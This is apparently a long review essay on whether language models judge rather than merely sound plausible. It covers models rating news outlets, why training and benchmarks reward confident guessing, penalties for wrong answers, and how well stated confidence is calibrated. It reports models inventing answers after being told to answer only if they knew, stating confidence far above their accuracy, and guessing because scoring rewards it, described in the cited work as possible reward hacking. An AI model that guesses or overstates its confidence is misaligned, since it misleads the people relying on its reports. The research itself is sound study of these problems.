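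Zheng and colleagues then compared two rules for assertion: say only what you believe, and say only what you have proper justification for. The rules conflict when Robin has engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but does not believe it. When asked what she was likely to say, nearly all the models rated it possible that she would say the walkway is not safe. Overall, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models' answers fitted the belief rule better than the justification rule. In Plato's terms, they predicted that Robin would voice her doxa. This need not be a mistake, because the question was what Robin would probably say, and people often say what they believe despite the evidence.

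The models were less consistent when they had to work backwards from a sentence. Many answered that Robin could say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that" in this situation, although they had ruled it out when asked what she would say. Written reasoning made this mismatch more frequent. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning, so Zheng and colleagues suspect that these models were recalling a rule about the paradox rather than working out what Robin was thinking. They treat the written reasoning only as supporting evidence, since it may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

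## Rating news outlets: the same verdict on different grounds

A model can repeat from its training text that the Earth is round, but judging whether a news site deserves trust usually takes some work, such as finding out who owns it and whether it corrects its mistakes. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that agree with experts' verdicts reach them in the same way. They suspect not, and use "epistemia" to mean the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

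### Six models and two sets of expert ratings

The expert ratings came from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that apply fixed rules to thousands of news sites. The researchers began with 7,715 English-language sites, downloaded the homepages they could still reach and kept only the text. This left 2,286 sites, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Six models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick) read each homepage and had to rate the site, state its political orientation and give keywords to explain the rating. They received no examples and no definition of "reliable".

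The models matched NewsGuard's ratings for 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. Llama 4 Maverick classified 35 per cent of these as unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32 per cent. Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated 916 of the sites. The models often matched more than 90 per cent of its high and low credibility ratings, but Llama 4 Maverick classified 77 per cent of the medium credibility sites as unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 75 per cent. The models could choose only reliable or unreliable, and neither is correct for a medium credibility site, so these last figures mainly show how readily the two models classify a site as unreliable.

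A model can identify nearly all unreliable sites and still often be wrong when it calls a site unreliable. Llama 4 Maverick rated about 416 reliable sites as unreliable. Even if it caught 97 per cent of the unreliable ones, or 1,065 sites, only 72 per cent of its "unreliable" verdicts would agree with NewsGuard's. At least 82 per cent of its favourable verdicts agreed. The 72 per cent figure is as high as it is partly because about half the sites in the sample were unreliable. If only one in ten of the sites a reader visits were unreliable, then at the same error rates fewer than a quarter of the sites the model rated unreliable would be so.

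The errors also had a political pattern. Loru and colleagues drew 40 sites from each combination of NewsGuard's political label and reliability rating, and repeated this 10,000 times. Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models rated right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers do not take this as a sign of partisan preference. Extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training text, so a model may give reliable right-leaning journalism a lower rating because it shares some of the same vocabulary. But the comparison uses NewsGuard's ratings as the standard, so it can't distinguish bias in the models from bias in those ratings.

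### Evidence about the models' grounds

The keywords also suggest that the models respond to vocabulary. The models often justified good ratings with terms for neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, and bad ones with "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias". When asked to pick out the words on the page that had decided the rating, they often chose "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable sites, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick favoured "local news" for reliable ones. The keywords that only summarised a page were much the same for reliable and unreliable sites.

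The keywords are weak evidence of what produced the ratings. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, prints a prompt in which the model has to give the rating first and the keywords afterwards. A model writes its reply in order, so the keywords cannot have influenced the rating, though both may come from the same processing. As with Ingrid and the black cat, the stated reason may not be the one that produced the verdict. A better test would be to rewrite a page in calmer language without changing its claims and see whether the rating changes. The published paper reports no such test. The keywords support the claim Loru and colleagues make in its abstract, that models "may rely" on lexical associations (learned links between words and verdicts), but not their outright statement in the conclusions that models work through such associations.

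Stronger evidence came from giving the models only a site's web address. Loru and colleagues scored the ratings by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are correct (precision, *P*) with the share of the positive cases that it finds (recall, *R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Gemini scored 0.78 when given only a site's address and 0.86 when given the homepage, while GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models can therefore do nearly as well without reading the site, presumably by drawing on information about it in their training text. They may still use the homepage when they have it, and Gemini clearly gained from reading it.

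People also normally rely on reputation. An article in Scientific American lists readers' expectations about an outlet among the steps people take to judge a news claim, and says language models cannot carry out these steps. But ratings based on an address alone look very much like such expectations.

### Fifty volunteers and one model

To compare procedures as well as verdicts, the researchers gave the same structured task to 50 volunteers with no fact-checking training and to a group of agents, programs in which a model uses tools to complete a task. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Volunteers and agents chose five of six criteria and ranked them, read a site's homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion and decided whether it was reliable. Each volunteer rated six Italian-language sites. The comparison covers 27 sites because others blocked the agents.

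Nearly all the volunteers and models ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini also consistently ranked ownership transparency (whether a site discloses who owns and funds it) among its top three criteria. The volunteers rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

Gemini identified all the unreliable sites but did poorly on the reliable ones. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini also rejected 77 per cent of the sites that the volunteers considered reliable.

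These results complicate the idea that models and people reach the same verdict on different grounds. The models agreed with experts, but the researchers compared the models' criteria with those of untrained volunteers, who often disagreed with Gemini. Gemini's attention to ownership was closer to what professional fact-checkers do, while the volunteers relied more on how a site sounds. Loru and colleagues suggest that people put accuracy first because they reason deliberately, and that models do so because of word associations. The rankings cannot show this, since both the people and the models made them before reading any site. The volunteers also had only about three minutes per site, which is not enough to check many facts.

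*The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* (2025), Sapienza University of Rome's press release about the study, goes further than the paper by claiming that the results show how AI platforms "influence what millions of people consider to be 'true'". The experiment did not measure such influence, because the volunteers made their own ratings and the researchers did not test whether a model's rating would change them.

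### From one task to all language models

Two months after the paper appeared, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) extended epistemia to generative language models generally in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They define it as the structural condition in which linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation. They argue for the extension but report no new experiment.

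Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the probabilities a model uses to generate text separate likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones. Larger models estimate these probabilities better, but on this view they still do not evaluate anything. In their account, human judgment passes through seven stages in which evidence and other people can correct it. Models differ from people at every stage, so they give even correct answers without evaluating them. The news experiment supports only some of these premises.

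| Difference from people | Claim about language models | Support from the news experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | They start from text, without perception or social experience | None; the volunteers also judged web pages |
| Parsing | They cut text into tokens and do not interpret a situation | None |
| Experience | They have statistical associations in place of memories and concepts | Some, from the address-only ratings and the keywords |
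| Motivation | They have no goals or emotions | None |
| Causality | They follow correlations and have no causal models | Weak, from the errors on right-leaning sites |
| Metacognition | They cannot monitor their uncertainty or withhold judgment | None; the task offered only two ratings |
| Value | They have no values and nothing at stake | None |

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024), an earlier audit of eight models, found that larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information. This counts against the claim that models must always give an answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard a sentence such as "I'm not sure" as likely text that doesn't reflect how confident the model is. But researchers can test whether a model tends to decline the questions it would get wrong, and whether its internal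 activity contains signals of doubt.

The premise about truth is also too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that a model's output is grounded only when its probabilities happen to coincide with the facts or when something outside the model constrains them. This makes the match sound accidental, but the facts shape the training text, which in turn shapes the probabilities, as in the "Canberra" example.

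The larger claim is also hard to disprove. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that epistemia persists even when a system's answers are accurate and calibrated, because it comes from the architecture. Yet they recommend testing whether a system abstains when it should and whether its conclusions hold up when familiar correlations break. A system could pass every such test and still have the same architecture. If passing counts as evidence against epistemia, then epistemia depends partly on behaviour, and some systems may avoid it. Otherwise, the claim follows from a definition of judgment that excludes language models from the start.

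### When the cues and the facts part

A reliabilist can accept that the models rate outlets by vocabulary and reputation and still hold that the ratings have some warrant if they mostly agree with those of careful experts. The agreement is also unlike Smith's luck with the ten coins, as long as sites that write about the "deep state" are unreliable more often than others. But the warrant depends on vocabulary and reputation remaining correlated with reliability.

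If intruders took over a respected newspaper's website and posted invented stories in its usual style, a model that sees only the address would still call the site reliable. A model that reads the homepage might do the same, because the neutral tone usually goes with good journalism. An expert rating from the month before would also be wrong, and many readers would be fooled, but the expert could phone the newsroom or look for the same story elsewhere. The day before the attack, the model's rating was correct and based on the newspaper's long record, which seems a decent reason to trust it. This gave the rating some warrant, but not enough to make it dependable after a change that left the name and style the same.

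The cues can also mislead without a break-in. If NewsGuard's ratings are right, this happens with trustworthy right-leaning outlets, where the experiment found more errors. The generality problem arises again here, because a model may be fairly reliable at rating news sites overall but much less reliable at rating conservative ones. An unfavourable verdict on a conservative newspaper therefore deserves less weight than the overall figures suggest.

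It is hard to establish what the right grounds for a news rating would have been. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) used two technical tasks where measurements could check both a model's actions and its explanations. In compiler optimisation, which means improving how a compiler translates source code into machine instructions, models often acted successfully but misidentified why their actions worked. Actions did better than explanations by 31 percentage points. In choosing the settings for training a machine-learning system, explanations did better than actions by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not tell from their coherence which kind of failure had occurred. The 61-point swing between the tasks has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 91 points, and two tasks are too few to show how common either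 pattern is.

### Warrant from the surrounding practice

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, agree that a fluent answer can pass for knowledge, but they think Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare the wrong things: a human with a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that catch mistakes, and a model without the search tools, interface and users that surround it in practice. Much of the reported difference therefore comes from the comparison itself. Cabitza and Colombo also object to treating tokenisation as the machine's counterpart of perception. Writing a legal argument by hand requires moving a pen, but describing the pen's movement would not show whether the argument is sound.

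The news experiment gives this objection some support. The volunteers had bodies, memories and goals, but their ratings did not match NewsGuard's. NewsGuard has written criteria and a procedure for applying them. If its ratings are a good standard, as the experiment assumes, much of their quality comes from that procedure rather than from capacities everyone has.

Cabitza and Colombo attribute the fault to a separation between discourse and the practices that would warrant it, which they call "epistemic schizologia", from the Greek for "divide" and "discourse". A generated text may have the vocabulary, qualifications and orderly argument of real research but give readers no way to trace its claims to documents or observations, even when every claim is true. An interface makes this worse if it presents a plausible draft as a finished result and hides disagreement among the sources.

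The main example compares two clinicians who use the same model. One asks it a question directly. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, points out conflicts between sources and requires her to verify each claim before it enters the medical record. The second clinician has better reason to rely on what she records, although the model generates text in the same way for both. Being able to explain this difference is an advantage over an account that looks only inside the model.

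However, a check may be recorded without being done, as when a hurried clinician signs without reading the guideline. Cabitza and Colombo warn against decorative citations and want evaluations to measure whether users find errors and recover sources, but they report no such measurements. The model's accuracy also matters. If the clinician catches half of all errors, two will remain in the record when the model makes four, but only one when it makes two.

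### Systems that search and run tools

Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider search, tools and external memory "partial mitigations". They think these additions may even worsen epistemia, because they make answers more persuasive while responsibility remains unclear. Cabitza and Colombo reply that such additions can reconnect a claim with its evidence. Neither paper measures which effect is larger.

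Language models with tools can verify some claims. Verifying a claim means comparing it with something that could show it to be false, and giving it up if it fails. Suppose a model outputs the claim that its program sorts a list, then runs the program and gets back an unsorted list. That result is added to the context and can change the next answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that generative systems have no internal place where claims can be tested or withdrawn. This may be true of the network alone, but the larger system has tested the claim, and the claim failed. The model may still choose a poor test or ignore the result.

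A language model may also not look for evidence at all. In the earlier version of their study, Loru and colleagues gave agents based on Gemini and GPT a web search tool and asked them to rate 71 news outlets. The instructions told the agents to consider after each step whether the tools could improve the assessment. The Gemini agent used the search tool for 23 per cent of the outlets and the GPT agent for 20 per cent. Some of these searches may have replaced pages that would not download, which the instructions allowed. The agents were also told not to look up human ratings of the outlets, which would have been one of the easiest checks. The experiment dates from early 2025, and its rates may not apply to later systems.

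Web search also brings back the task of rating sources, because the system has to decide which of the returned pages to rely on. The output of running a program, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's reputation. If the system judges pages by familiar names and a neutral tone, it may accept and cite an invented story from the hijacked newspaper. Checking other outlets could expose the story, but only if they did their own reporting instead of copying it.

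## A stranger's birthday: why training produces confident guesses

Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has his birthday in autumn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the date of his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each reply contained only a date, so someone who asked once would have had no sign that the next attempt would produce a different one.

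Kalai and colleagues call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations and trace them to how models are pretrained and tested. Pretraining makes a model produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, even if its training text contains no mistakes. Developers then judge models by tests on which a guess scores better than admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds an experiment.

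### Recognising a true statement and producing one

Pretraining text carries no labels that mark statements as true or false. To show what follows from this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid. Half the statements in this imaginary test are valid ones drawn from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test. If *E* is the set of possible errors, a statement counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. For a model trained on error-free text, they prove that

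error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, *V* is the set of valid statements and δ measures a kind of miscalibration.

The proof considers the two ways to fail the test. The first is that a false statement has a probability above the threshold. This adds 1/(2|*E*|) to the misclassification rate, but the model produces the statement with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, at least twice as much. The second is that a true statement falls below the threshold. A calibrated model produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. The true ones can account for only a little of that probability, because each has less than 1/|*E*|, so false ones make up the rest.

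Suppose a model has to state the birthdays of 1,000 people it has never read about. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. With no pattern to go on, the model gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000. It therefore classifies every statement as invalid and gets half the test wrong. Here δ is zero, so the error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 0.997.

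Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells anything. Other mistakes happen because the model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3", probably in part because it processes the word in chunks such as "EEP". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text.

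The δ in the theorem is defined over the group of statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements in this group and how often they occur in real text. Expected calibration error instead measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if raising or lowering the probability of the whole group would predict the text better, the training algorithm could still make that change. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because people mostly write other things.

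Kalai and colleagues write that models should be "poorly calibrated" after their later training. They mean only that a good chatbot should not imitate the statistics of its training text. A chatbot that declines to give strangers' birthdays can still be right 80 per cent of the time when it says it is 80 per cent sure.

### Facts that appear once

A real collection of text mentions Einstein's birthday many times and most people's birthdays rarely or never. For this mixed case, Kalai and colleagues prove a second theorem about what they call arbitrary facts. It assumes that:

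- each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and does not depend on the answers to other questions;
- each training example either gives the correct answer or says "I don't know";
- there is only one way to write each answer;
- users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training text.

Let *N* be the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by *N*. Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent and whatever the learning algorithm,

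error rate ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose that 20 per cent of a billion training examples about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears only once. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The third term is about 0.0050. The model must then give a wrong date for at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 ≈ 0.19 of the questions, less any miscalibration. This minimum is close to the lowest achievable error rate, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method with an error rate of no more than about 0.20. With less data the theorem is weaker. The minimum falls to about 0.08 with a million examples, and with ten thousand it is below zero, which places no limit on the error rate.

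The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much is missing from the training data. If we removed one example from that data at random, the chance that its fact appeared nowhere else would be exactly the singleton rate. A user's next question is much like the removed example, so about 20 per cent of questions will concern people who do not appear in the training data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once. Its errors come from the birthdays that never appear, and a calibrated base model gives dates for those people as readily as its training text does.

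Kalai and colleagues also put the result more loosely, saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. This is easy to misread because the theorem's singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If 100 training examples consist of 80 about eight celebrities and one about each of 20 strangers, the singleton rate is 20 per cent, even though strangers make up 71 per cent of the people. The 20 per cent in the looser version is an illustration, not a measurement of any real collection.

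The bound first appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their example was a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind will mostly write falsehoods. If half of such sentences appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it generates. The 2025 paper added user questions and the option to answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026), which derives further bounds of this type, points out that one form of the 2023 result gives no meaningful bound for a large enough collection without a further assumption about the probabilities.

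The theorem does not explain every hallucination. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, but Kalai and Vempala note that most publications appear in many places, such as the author's web page, catalogues and other papers' references. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low. They suggest the network may instead store titles less reliably than a database would.

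### Tests on which guessing pays

Developers train chatbots further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors, so the theorem alone cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates. To explain this, Kalai and colleagues look at how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* points on average. Guessing a birthday therefore earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is still more than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its marking scheme could still rank an honest refusal below a fair answer with made-up details.

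The effect on rankings can be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 52 per cent. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined 1 per cent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first because it got two more questions right per hundred, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

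Test scores affect a model through its developers, who, Kalai and colleagues argue, choose training data, methods and finished models partly by score. The incentive is more direct when developers train a model on questions with checkable answers and reward only correct answers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate their effects empirically. DeepSeek-V3 may have guessed because its training rewarded guesses, or because it could not reliably detect that it lacked the date.

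Experiments with different rewards are better evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some reward for "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. So the reward does affect how often a model guesses. But rewarding abstention can go too far, as the title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) suggests. If a model declines every question, it receives the same reward every time, and the training algorithm has nothing to learn from.

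### A penalty that makes honesty pay

The proposed repair is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. An answer with chance *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

If *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), this is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 70 per cent it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. A guess at a stranger's birthday costs an average of 2.99 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any chance above two-thirds.)

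Exam boards have long used such penalties, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and that the main benchmarks should adopt it. If the penalty isn't stated, a mistake could lose no points or nine, and no single guessing strategy is best in both cases. The rule rewards only the chance of being right, so Gettier's Smith would still receive full marks, but it does stop rewarding answers that have almost no support.

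To see how scoring affects the choice between methods, they tested a simple check on four models with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined to answer. The table shows the percentages when no penalty was stated. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

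| Model | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check would have caught DeepSeek's three birthdays, since no two agreed. It removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model, from about two wrong answers for each right one with Gemini to about four with GPT-5. But it lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who wants to rank high on accuracy has a reason not to use it. With a stated penalty of one point, the check improved every model's score. It also helped with a stated penalty of zero, but in that case the researchers had it pick the better of the two answers instead of declining, so this result is little evidence about the effect of declining.

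In the same experiment, when the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models declined more often but still scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Stating the penalty is therefore not enough if a model overestimates its chance of being right. The experiment also did not test whether new scoring rules would lead developers to train better models.

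### Search, abstention and refusals

The theorem matters less once a model can look things up, because search greatly reduces the number of questions for which the model has no evidence, but the model still needs to decline the rest. Kalai and Vempala themselves recommend consulting a database of facts, and a date copied from an obituary has a warrant that a guess lacks. However, Kalai and colleagues argue that search will sometimes find nothing, and ordinary scoring then still rewards a guess. This seems right for private people, whose birthdays may not be on any web page. Search can also return the birthday of someone else with the same name, and the model then has to notice the mismatch.

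People also disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with a computable standard of truth on every possible input. OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, though The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, suggests nearly the opposite. The proof and OpenAI's claim are compatible if "I don't know" counts as a failure to match the standard but not as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a stored list and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

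That example shows that a model can always abstain, but declining every question is useless, so the difficulty is in declining the right ones. OpenAI observes that a small model with no Māori can refuse a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to determine whether it has enough to answer. DeepSeek-V3 was explicitly allowed to decline and gave a date anyway. Whether models contain signals good enough for this decision is an empirical question, but the four models' negative scores show that in late 2025 they were not using such signals well enough for high stakes.

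Users might also dislike a chatbot that refuses half their questions, as GPT-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA. That figure exaggerates the problem, because such tests use unusually obscure questions. Kalai and colleagues did not study how users react to refusals, so we don't know how many refusals people would tolerate. How often a model should refuse also depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A model that knows only the season of a birthday can also give a partial answer, such as "sometime in autumn", instead of refusing.

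### Wrong answers since 2025

One widely used benchmark, AA-Omniscience, deducts points for errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, released it in November 2025 with about 6,000 expert-level questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best score was 13. Artificial Analysis later scored GPT-6 Astra at 44 on the original questions.

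Each model's answers in the table are calculated from figures that Artificial Analysis publishes. The last two models were tested on version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so their results are not strictly comparable with the others. The final column shows the same answers rescored with the penalty of 3 from the example above.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Score with penalty of 3 |
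|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | −64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | −11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 44 |

The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro supports the idea that developers can alter how often a model guesses. In Artificial Analysis's figures, the two models gave almost the same number of right answers, but wrong answers fell by nearly half because the newer model declined to answer more often. Google may have changed many things between the two, so this doesn't show that a new scoring rule caused the improvement. Not every developer moved the same way. Artificial Analysis found GPT-5.5 more accurate than either Gemini model, but it answered wrongly on about 86 per cent of the questions it did not get right.

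Guessing remains common among the strongest models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but about a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with less than a tenth for Gemini 4 Carbon. A reader who sees only one answer from each would have more reason to believe Carbon's, even though Fable's accuracy is 9 points higher. Carbon scores higher than Fable when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one, and it leads by 42 points when the penalty is three times that credit.

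## Short questions: do "probably" and "90 per cent" track being right?

Someone who asks a chatbot one question doesn't see how it scored on thousands of others, but the reply may include a sign of how far to trust it, such as "probably" or "I'm 90 per cent sure". Researchers test these signs on many short questions with known answers. They record the model's answers, measure its confidence in one or more ways, and check whether the confident answers are right more often than the doubtful ones.

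### One question, four measures of confidence

One of the questions in Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. The options are Linus Pauling, Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, and the right answer is Sugeno. Suppose a model picks him. Researchers could then measure its confidence in four ways, shown here with invented figures:

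- They ask the model how sure it is, and it writes "90 per cent".
- They ask the question without the options, and it writes "It was probably Sugeno". "Probably" is an epistemic marker, a word or phrase that signals certainty or doubt. To compare it with accuracy, they have to decide what number it stands for.
- They read the token probabilities at the point where the model is about to write the number of its option. These are 0.62 for Sugeno, 0.30 for Tanaka, 0.07 for Pauling and 0.01 for Golden Gate, so its confidence is 0.62.
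- They ask the question ten more times. Four of the replies name someone else, so its confidence is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

We can't tell from one answer which measure is better calibrated, though 90 per cent may look like the best of these figures because the model was right.

Each measure also depends on the researchers' choices. In the fourth, a reply of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it counts in Sugeno's favour. In the third, the model may be about to write a sentence instead of a number. Suppose it gives 0.06 to Sugeno's number, 0.04 to the other three numbers together and 0.90 to "The". Its confidence in Sugeno is 0.06 if we read the probability directly, or 0.6 if we count only the valid options. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that switching between these definitions changed the calibration error of small models by 0.149 on average.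 In the most extreme case, the error fell from 0.891 to 0.066.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was correct. Large models did this fairly well on familiar kinds of question. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's token probabilities matched its accuracy closely on a multiple-choice exam before preference training, but much less closely afterwards. Karmakar and Chatterjee's summary of later research on stated confidence is that larger preference-trained models can sometimes put useful estimates into words, but models are often overconfident, especially on harder tasks.

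After training, a model's probabilities can be poorly calibrated and still contain information about which answers are right. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's token probabilities were far too extreme, and corrected them by dividing the model's scores by 4.1 before applying the softmax. This lowers a probability of 0.97 to about 0.50 when the other three options have 0.01 each. The corrected probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.046 and separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 90 per cent, although options like Golden Gate make the questions easier than they would be in a real conversation.

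### Stated numbers

Users can't usually see token probabilities, so the numbers that a model writes matter more in practice. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested these written numbers in small open models, which developers use when a large model would be too slow or expensive, or when data has to stay on the user's device. Their main results on confidence come from five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After each answer, they asked the model for the probability that it was right. They used five benchmarks and five prompt wordings, with 500 questions for each combination.

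The worst results were on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question. All five models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy, by 60 to 78 percentage points on average. The table gives the calibration errors, where 0 is perfect.

| Model | Right answers | Error of token probabilities | Error of stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
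| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 0.13 | 0.71 |

Gemma was right 16 per cent of the time but stated an average confidence of about 94 per cent. Llama's token probabilities were close to its accuracy, but its stated confidence was not. This can happen because ordinary text generation has no step that copies token probabilities into stated confidence.

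On the four easier benchmarks, the percentages that models stated were often about as well calibrated as their token probabilities, and sometimes better. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that attaches "90 per cent" to every answer will look well calibrated on any test where 90 per cent of its answers are right.

Some of the apparent failures in such experiments come from the marking. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for step-by-step reasoning on a test of school science, a program that read only the first character of each reply scored Qwen at 10 per cent, down from 90. The score returned to 90 when they added "Final answer:" to the end of the same reasoning and let the model complete it with a letter. Anyone who missed this problem could have concluded that Qwen was badly overconfident. Models may also fail to give a number. With one wording, Mistral gave a readable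 confidence in almost none of its replies on three of the five benchmarks, so an average of the numbers it did give would have covered only a few of its answers.

These models are much weaker than the ones behind popular chatbots, so the MMLU-Pro result is not an estimate for those. Some evidence suggests that the basic problem isn't limited to small models. Kumaran and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two other models to rate their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

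### "Probably" and "possibly"

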